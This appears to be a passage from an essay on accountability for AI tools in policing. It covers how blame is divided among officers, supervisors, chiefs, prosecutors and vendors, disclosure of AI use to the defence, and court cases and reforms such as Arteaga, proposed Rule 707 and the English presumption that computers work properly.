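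Blaming those lawyers seems fair, because they could have looked up each citation in a few minutes and were free not to sign. It would also be fair to blame the officer on Mill Road for signing that a man "reached into his jacket" if he never played the recording. Neither the officer in *Gibson* nor the Derbyshire detective, if the criminal allegations are true, could claim to have been caught in a crumple zone, because the slant came from the instructions they typed.

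The argument is much weaker for the voice note, because threatening DC Shah with dismissal would not make a message ranked 10,240th appear on her screen. It is also unfair to treat missing an omission as a personal failing if the force's own tests show that most of its officers miss such omissions. Such blame may even make evidence worse, because an officer who expects punishment for an error has a reason not to report it.

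She does, however, control what she claims. If she certifies that she reviewed the whole phone, she should answer for that false claim, even though someone else designed the search. If she accurately states the limits of her review, responsibility for the unread items moves to the people who decided to leave them unread. Personal responsibility is then compatible with Elish's warning, provided that somebody accepts responsibility for the part the officer has declined to certify. Otherwise, limited certificates would protect officers and leave the defendant with nobody to hold to account.

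Blame for an AI error can extend beyond the officer who used the tool. Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, retired in January 2026 after a report by the force included a football match that Copilot had invented. Police Professional reports that the misuse of Copilot contributed to his decision. However, the match was only one of eight inaccuracies that the inspectorate found in the report, and the affair had attracted national attention. A chief constable is unlikely to leave office over an error in an ordinary case, such as a missing voice note in a street robbery.

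### Dividing the duties

| Person | Duties | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Check the output, keep prompts and notes, state what she has not reviewed | Errors she could have found, instructions she gave the software, claims she could not support |
| Supervisor | Approve queries and cut-offs, provide time, respond to refusals | A deadline or cut-off that made the check impossible, and pressure to sign |
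| Chief | Test tools before use, write rules that officers can follow, train officers, measure reviewers | Using an untested tool, or keeping one after tests show that review fails |
| Prosecutor | Read the limits, request further searches, refuse a document she cannot rely on | Treating a limited certificate as a complete one |
| Vendor | Describe the product accurately, keep the promised logs, report faults and changes | Concealed faults, missing records and claims that its tests do not support |

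These duties can overlap. If DS Cole pressed DC Shah to sign an unqualified certificate and she did, both are at fault, and his share of the blame does not reduce hers.

*Police AI Policies*, a set of model rules for American agencies, gives several of these duties to a Chief AI Officer, who must have each system evaluated before deployment, arrange training, handle complaints from people the system may have harmed, and audit the logs every year. Officers must tell the prosecutor which AI systems they used and certify that they have reviewed any AI-written report for accuracy. The rules provide for sanctions, up to dismissal, for anyone who accesses or uses a system in breach of the policy. They set no comparable penalty for an agency that buys a system without evaluating it properly, so users are still the most exposed to punishment.

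CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) assigns considerations to chief officers, managers and users. It covers the whole life of a system, from design and procurement to decommissioning, which matters because some of the decisions that determine what DC Shah can check come years before her search. *AI in policing*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, argues that human oversight must be "real, informed and supported". JUSTICE wants an independent central body to set mandatory standards and help forces test against them. With 43 forces buying their own tools, this seems more realistic than expecting each chief to employ enough people who can test a language model.

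### Contract terms and the power to refuse

Murray says he asks every AI company whether its tool is effective and whether it is responsible, by which he means transparent, explainable and robust. A force needs to turn the answers into terms it can enforce. Besides the logs required for reconstruction, the contract should commit the vendor to:

- let the force test the product on its own recordings and phone data, before purchase and after each major update
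- give notice before changing a model or its hidden instructions, and let the force keep the old version until it has tested the new one
- report any fault that could affect evidence within a fixed number of days, even if another customer found it, and identify the outputs affected
- provide someone who can explain the product to a court
- pay for repeating searches that a fault in the product has spoiled

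Products of this kind often tell users to verify every result, and the contract should also limit the effect of that instruction. A vendor can reasonably expect an officer to check a draft against a recording, but it should not be able to hold her responsible for items that the product hides and gives her no practical way to sample. Vendors will presumably charge more for such terms, and a small force has little bargaining power, so PoliceAI or a group of forces may have to negotiate them.

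None of this helps an officer who has to sign by a deadline whatever she thinks of the search. *Information for police* describes the IOPC's report line for officers, but the line is for concerns about crimes and conduct serious enough for disciplinary action. An officer who thinks a search was too narrow needs a quicker and less drastic way to object.

A force could adopt a short written rule that lets an officer decline to sign, or to use a tool, if she identifies the step she cannot reconstruct or check. A named supervisor would have to respond the same day by giving her time to redo the step, agreeing a stated limit or withdrawing the output. The supervisor would not be allowed to order her to sign, and the refusal would not count against her in an appraisal. Requiring her to name the step should discourage refusals meant only to avoid work.

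The force would then have given her the information, competence, time and authority that make oversight meaningful, and could fairly blame her if she still signed something false. For the friend's phone, DC Shah would write that the only query concerned the stolen phone and that nobody had tested the suspect's account. DS Cole could give her another day, enough to open everything the friend sent or received around the time of the robbery, including the cousin's voice note.

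## Disclosing the software's part to the defence and the court

If DS Cole refuses the extra day, the suspect's lawyer may be the last person who could find the cousin's voice note. She does not have the friend's phone and may not know that software chose what DC Shah read, so her chance of finding the note depends on what the prosecutor discloses to her.

### What the defence needs

| The prosecutor discloses | The lawyer can then |
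|---|---|
| Notice that police used a tool, and for which step | Ask for the rest before her client decides how to plead |
| The product and version | Look for known faults, or have an expert test the same version |
| The query, prompt and settings | See whether anyone searched for her client's account |
| The log | Find the step that removed an item her client describes |
| Error rates, with the test conditions | Judge whether the tests resembled this case |
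| The excluded items, or a way to search them | Look for the evidence itself |

If the police disclose only that they used software, a defence lawyer knows there is something to ask about. But if a force uses the same tool on every phone, the notice will be identical in every file and will not help her pick out the cases where the software missed something. The search query is much more useful. If it was "stolen phone outside the shops", she can argue that nobody looked for an alibi and that the police should search again. The error rate may even hurt her case, because a prosecutor can cite an estimated recall of 91% as proof of a thorough search.

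She gets the voice note only in the last row. The simplest arrangement is for the police to run her search terms across all 200,000 items and give her the relevant results. Her terms will reveal part of her case; a search for "sister" and "asleep", for example, would suggest an alibi. That matters little in England and Wales, where a defence statement has to give details of an alibi anyway. Where the defence has no such duty, an independent technician could run the search and keep the terms from the police.

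Many defendants are not even notified that AI was used. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says in The Hill's *How AI risks creating a ‘black box’* that most American jurisdictions do not require prosecutors to disclose AI use to the judge or the defence. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* points out that the acknowledgement officers sign in Draft One need not appear in the final report, so it may not reach the court.

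In England and Wales, a defendant who has served a defence statement can ask the court to order disclosure under section 8 of the 1996 Act if he has reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution has material it should have disclosed. His sister can give him reasonable cause for her own message, because she remembers sending it. The cousin sent his voice note to somebody else, so unless he comes forward, the lawyer has no particular item to ask for. She could instead ask the questions that Mondaq's commentator lists, about the model, its instructions and the testing. Those questions could lead to the note if the court accepts a one-sided query as reasonable cause, but they probably won't if it requires evidence of a particular missing item.

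### Cross-examining the officer from Mill Road

Suppose the street stop comes to trial a year later. The officer had made one correction to the software's draft, changing "reached into his jacket" to "reached toward his jacket", before signing it. The force kept his four lines of notes, the first draft, the recording and the log.

The defence barrister asks who wrote "Fearing that he had a weapon". The officer does not remember, but he can work out from the file that the software did, because the words are in the first draft and his notes do not mention a weapon. She asks how he checked the report. The log shows that he opened the draft at 18:40 and signed it at 18:43, and that nobody played the recording in between. He has to accept that he did not compare the report with the recording. The log cannot show how carefully he read the draft in those three minutes.

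She then plays the recording and asks who says "It's my mate's". The friend says it, so the signed report attributes a damaging remark to the wrong man. The recording also shows that the officer asked for identification just before the suspect's hand moved. Only the officer can say why he left that out of the report, but the draft probably did not mention it and he did not notice the omission.

Next she asks whether he was really afraid of a weapon, and he says he was. Neither the recording nor the log can confirm or refute this, but she can point out that a weapon first appears in text written by software, after he had made notes that didn't mention one. He may sincerely not know whether he would have mentioned being afraid if he hadn't read it in the draft. If he had written "thought he might have a knife" before opening the draft, he would have had a good answer.

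Finally, she asks why the software added a weapon. He should say he doesn't know, because neither his memory nor the file contains the reason. An expert from the supplier might describe how such errors arise, though perhaps not what caused this one.

If the force had deleted the first draft, the officer would have had to answer even the opening question from memory. According to Police1, Eric Atstupenas warns that drafts, prompts and logs may all become relevant in discovery, the American term for the exchange of evidence before trial. A difference between the first draft and the signed report could itself help the defendant. If an officer's credibility suffers, prosecutors may also have to disclose this in later cases, or may stop calling him as a witness.

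### Secret formulas and face recognition

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing although the company that produced it would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Eric Loomis's pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and he argued that he could not test a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the information used to calculate the scores, which came from public records and his own answers. It held that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing them to carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy.

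Checking the inputs would reveal a wrong number of convictions but not a badly chosen weight, just as the cousin's voice note ranked low despite a correct transcript. The warnings in *Loomis* are also a form of notice, but telling a judge that the method is secret does not help the judge correct the score.

A New Jersey appeal court went much further in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police had used face recognition to find a picture of Francisco Arteaga, which was then the basis for identifying and charging him with robbery. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) lists what his lawyer asked for:

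- the program's name, manufacturer, algorithms, error rates and source code
- the qualifications of the analyst who ran the search
- details of the database that held his photograph
- any changes the analyst had made to the surveillance stills

The trial judge refused. The appeal court's opinion, by Judge Hany Mawla (2023), reversed that decision and sent the case back.

The court faced a circular problem because a defendant is normally entitled to evidence that helps him, but he cannot show that an error rate would help before he has seen it. According to the New Jersey State Bar Foundation, Mawla reasoned that the technology was so new that nobody, including the judges, could tell whether the material would clear the defendant without seeing it. He wrote that a "Defendant must have the tools to impeach the State's case and sow reasonable doubt." EFF, which filed a brief on Arteaga's side,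 called the ruling a clear win, while Route Fifty called it hollow in a headline. A judge had ordered Arteaga held in jail until his trial, and a right to information is worth less to a defendant who is jailed while lawyers argue about it.

The two courts were deciding different questions. Loomis had admitted his offences, and the score was one of several influences on his sentence, whereas the police first suspected Arteaga because of the search. The reasoning in *Arteaga* also suits a message-ranking tool, since nobody can tell whether the excluded messages help the defence without reading them. But that reasoning depends partly on the technology being novel, and a prosecutor could argue that it no longer applies once courts are used to a tool.

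A later New Jersey case tests whether the right still applies when other evidence supports the software's match. In *State v. Miles*, an informant knew a man only as "Fat Daddy". Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* reports that officers took pictures from a social media account, matched them to Tybear Miles's police photograph and showed it to the informant, who confirmed it. Miles's *Respondent's Supplemental Brief* adds that three other people then identified him in a shop video recorded about 90 minutes before the shooting. An appeal court upheld his right to the details, and the State appealed to the New Jersey Supreme Court, which was still receiving briefs in December 2025.

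As with a line-up, the informant's confirmation may add little to the software's match. Three people also recognised Miles in a different video, which is better evidence that the match was right, at least if they knew him. But it is a weak reason to withhold how police made the match, because the defence needs those details to work out which witnesses were independent of the software.

### Judge Ellis's footnote

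American courts have said less about AI-written police documents. The best-known remark is a footnote by a federal judge in Chicago, Sara Ellis (2025), in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a case about force used against protesters and journalists during immigration enforcement. One agent's body camera had recorded him asking ChatGPT to turn a brief sentence and several images into a narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that, to the extent agents use ChatGPT for use-of-force reports, this "further undermines their credibility" and may explain why the reports were inaccurate.

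She was careful to make this conditional. She did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error, and she distrusted the agents mainly because their accounts conflicted with video. One report, for example, described protesters as increasingly hostile, but the recording showed them standing at least thirty feet away when agents first used force. It is possible to show that a sentence is false without knowing how it was written, but knowing would help to decide whether the agent lied or signed something he had not checked. Her footnote leaves that question open.

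She cited the body-camera recording as her source for the agent's prompt. If he had typed the prompt later at a desk, a court might never have learned of it.

The ruling has no force as a precedent. The government appealed against the injunction that Ellis's opinion supported, and the plaintiffs dropped their case after the operation in Chicago appeared to have ended. In March 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated the injunction as overbroad and probably moot (*Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, 2026). The judges noted that nobody would now review Ellis's decision to disbelieve the government's witnesses. They said later cases should not adopt her findings without more detailed analysis, but did not hold that the findings were wrong. A defence lawyer can still cite the footnote as an example of what to look for, but not as proof that AI makes a report unreliable.

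Prosecutors have acted sooner than the courts. Police1 reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in September 2024 that they would not accept AI-assisted narratives, and that Connecticut's prosecutors have imposed a moratorium. A ban avoids disputes over drafts if officers obey it, but an officer who secretly uses a chatbot has a strong reason to keep no record.

### Proposed Rule 707

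In American federal courts, Rule 702 allows expert opinion only if the party offering it shows that it probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It is unclear whether the rule covers a computer's conclusion when no expert testifies. For example, an officer might run a face-matching program and report the match to the jury without knowing how the program works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply essentially the same tests to the program's output.

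The committee that drafts the evidence rules published a first version for comment in August 2025. It covered "machine-generated" evidence, a scope most commentators thought too broad. Judge Jesse Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* sets out a revised text that covers only AI. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain the system, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

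Under the accompanying draft note, a judge would usually consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The judge would also consider whether the system was tested in similar circumstances, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should in most cases find that the method has not been proved reliable, unless an expert can show a low error rate. This exception is close to London's argument that good testing can make up for a lack of explanation.

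Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect. In May 2026, the drafting committee decided not to put the revised text forward and planned to have technology experts examine it that autumn. The committee above it also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The revised text would need another round of public comment.

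Even if adopted, the proposal would not cover much of what police software does, because it applies only to AI output that somebody offers as evidence. In the robbery case, the prosecution would offer messages that people wrote, and the jury would never see the ranking that hid the voice note. The proposal might also not cover a face match that only supplied a lead, if the prosecution relied on a witness instead.

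### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the party relying on a computer record to prove that the machine had worked. Parliament repealed it in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice, with effect from 2000. A defendant now has to point to some evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to prove that there was none.

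The legal presumption that computers work correctly helped to produce one of Britain's largest miscarriages of justice. Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system for the Post Office, reported shortfalls in branch accounts that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, in cases that drew on its figures. The sub-postmasters could see that their accounts did not balance, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information about known faults. Without it, a defendant had little hope of producing the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

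The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The court mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose, so the presumption that computers work correctly was only part of the problem. If the Post Office had disclosed what it knew about Horizon's bugs, defendants could have challenged the figures under the existing law. But a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would also have found it harder to leave those bugs out of the case.

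The Ministry of Justice called for evidence in January 2025 on whether to change the presumption. The call closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law. The main objection to simply restoring section 69 is that almost all evidence now passes through a computer, so courts would waste time on proof that every phone and camera worked. A narrower duty might require the prosecution, when a system's output is in dispute, to disclose its known faults and relevant test results, both of which a sub-postmaster could have used.

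Reforming the presumption would help the robbery suspect less, because the program that ranked the cousin's voice note 10,240th was working as its makers intended. It measured similarity to the query. A language model that adds a plausible weapon to a report is also running normally. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, fears a "computer says no" culture in which people treat flawed outputs as neutral and unchallengeable. Even without a legal presumption, a court can treat outputs this way if it checks that the computer worked without asking whether it did the right job.

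### A model law on disclosure

The Policing Project's *Police disclosure of ai* presents a model statute that American states could adopt. Police would have to disclose in their reports that they had used AI, so that prosecutors know and can tell defendants. Each agency would also have to inventory the AI it uses in investigations and publish a policy on it. The Policing Project argues that prosecutors and defence lawyers are the system's quality control and cannot check tools they don't know about.

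The New York State Assembly bill *An act to amend the executive law* (2025) addresses much the same issues and shows in detail how the idea might work. It applies to AI that generates leads as well as AI that writes reports. Police would have to name each tool, briefly describe its role, and disclose any use within 20 days of an arrest. Agencies would also have to publish their internal validation summaries. This goes further than the inventory in *Police AI Policies*, which was drafted to spare agencies burdensome technical disclosures. The bill was in committee when last printed.

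The bill is stronger than California's law on reports written with generative AI. The audit trail would have to identify every change after the first draft and all the materials used, including phone records. That could give the barrister in the Mill Road case most of what she needs. For a tool that only ranks messages, though, the defence would receive just a name and a brief description, which is barely more than a notice. The bill does not require police to disclose the query or the cut-off, or to let anyone search the excluded items, and it does not provide for a court to exclude evidence when police break the rules.

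Adding those requirements for selection tools would be the most valuable change. An agency that already keeps a proper log could meet them with little extra work, and the defence could then follow up on the model statute's basic notice.

### Secrets, privacy and money

Suppliers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. *The Missing Algorithm*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts that trade secrecy encourages innovation but argues that American law now favours the supplier too heavily over the defendant. The conflict is usually smaller than it sounds, because queries and scores describe the investigation rather than the product. Source code does describe the product, but a judge can let a defence expert inspect it under an order not to share it. If the supplier still refuses, the court can exclude the output. Exclusion is a good remedy for an untested face match, but it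 doesn't help a defendant whose alibi evidence is missing, because there is nothing to exclude.

Police may also say that disclosure would teach criminals how to avoid detection. This concern deserves some weight, since offenders who learned which messaging apps a force's tools cannot read would presumably switch to them. But Wexler warns in *Law Enforcement Privilege* that police can use secrecy claims to block defendants' access systematically, so that judges never review what police did. As she puts it, "You can't question a secret you haven't been told." A judge can examine a sensitive method in private and decide what the defence needs. A blanket refusal is much harder to defend when the secret is a list of search terms from a finished investigation, because knowing that DC Shah searched for a stolen phone would not help other robbers avoid detection.

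Privacy is the best argument against handing over everything. The friend is not the defendant, and a victim's phone may contain far more intimate material than the friend's. Some victims would withdraw from the case if the defence could read it all. Searching for specific terms limits the intrusion. If a search for "Deano" and "sister" returns 150 items, an officer or independent lawyer can read them, remove anything plainly unrelated and pass on the rest. In a sexual offence case, a judge could approve the terms first. Whoever removes items should list them, so that this second round of filtering is not hidden from the defence.

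Money may matter more than any of these. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) observes that American criminal defendants are largely poor, struggle to obtain adequate discovery, and face pressure to plead guilty. A lawyer with 50 other clients cannot make use of a million lines of source code. Courts could pay for experts in the most serious cases. For the rest, an independent laboratory could test each product once and publish the results for every defendant to use. The internal summaries in the New York bill would be a start, although an agency is not well placed to judge a tool it has bought.

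The robbery suspect's lawyer doesn't need an expert to ask for a search. She only needs somebody to read the results, which might take half a day. But her client may plead guilty to get out of jail, and she would have to ask before then.
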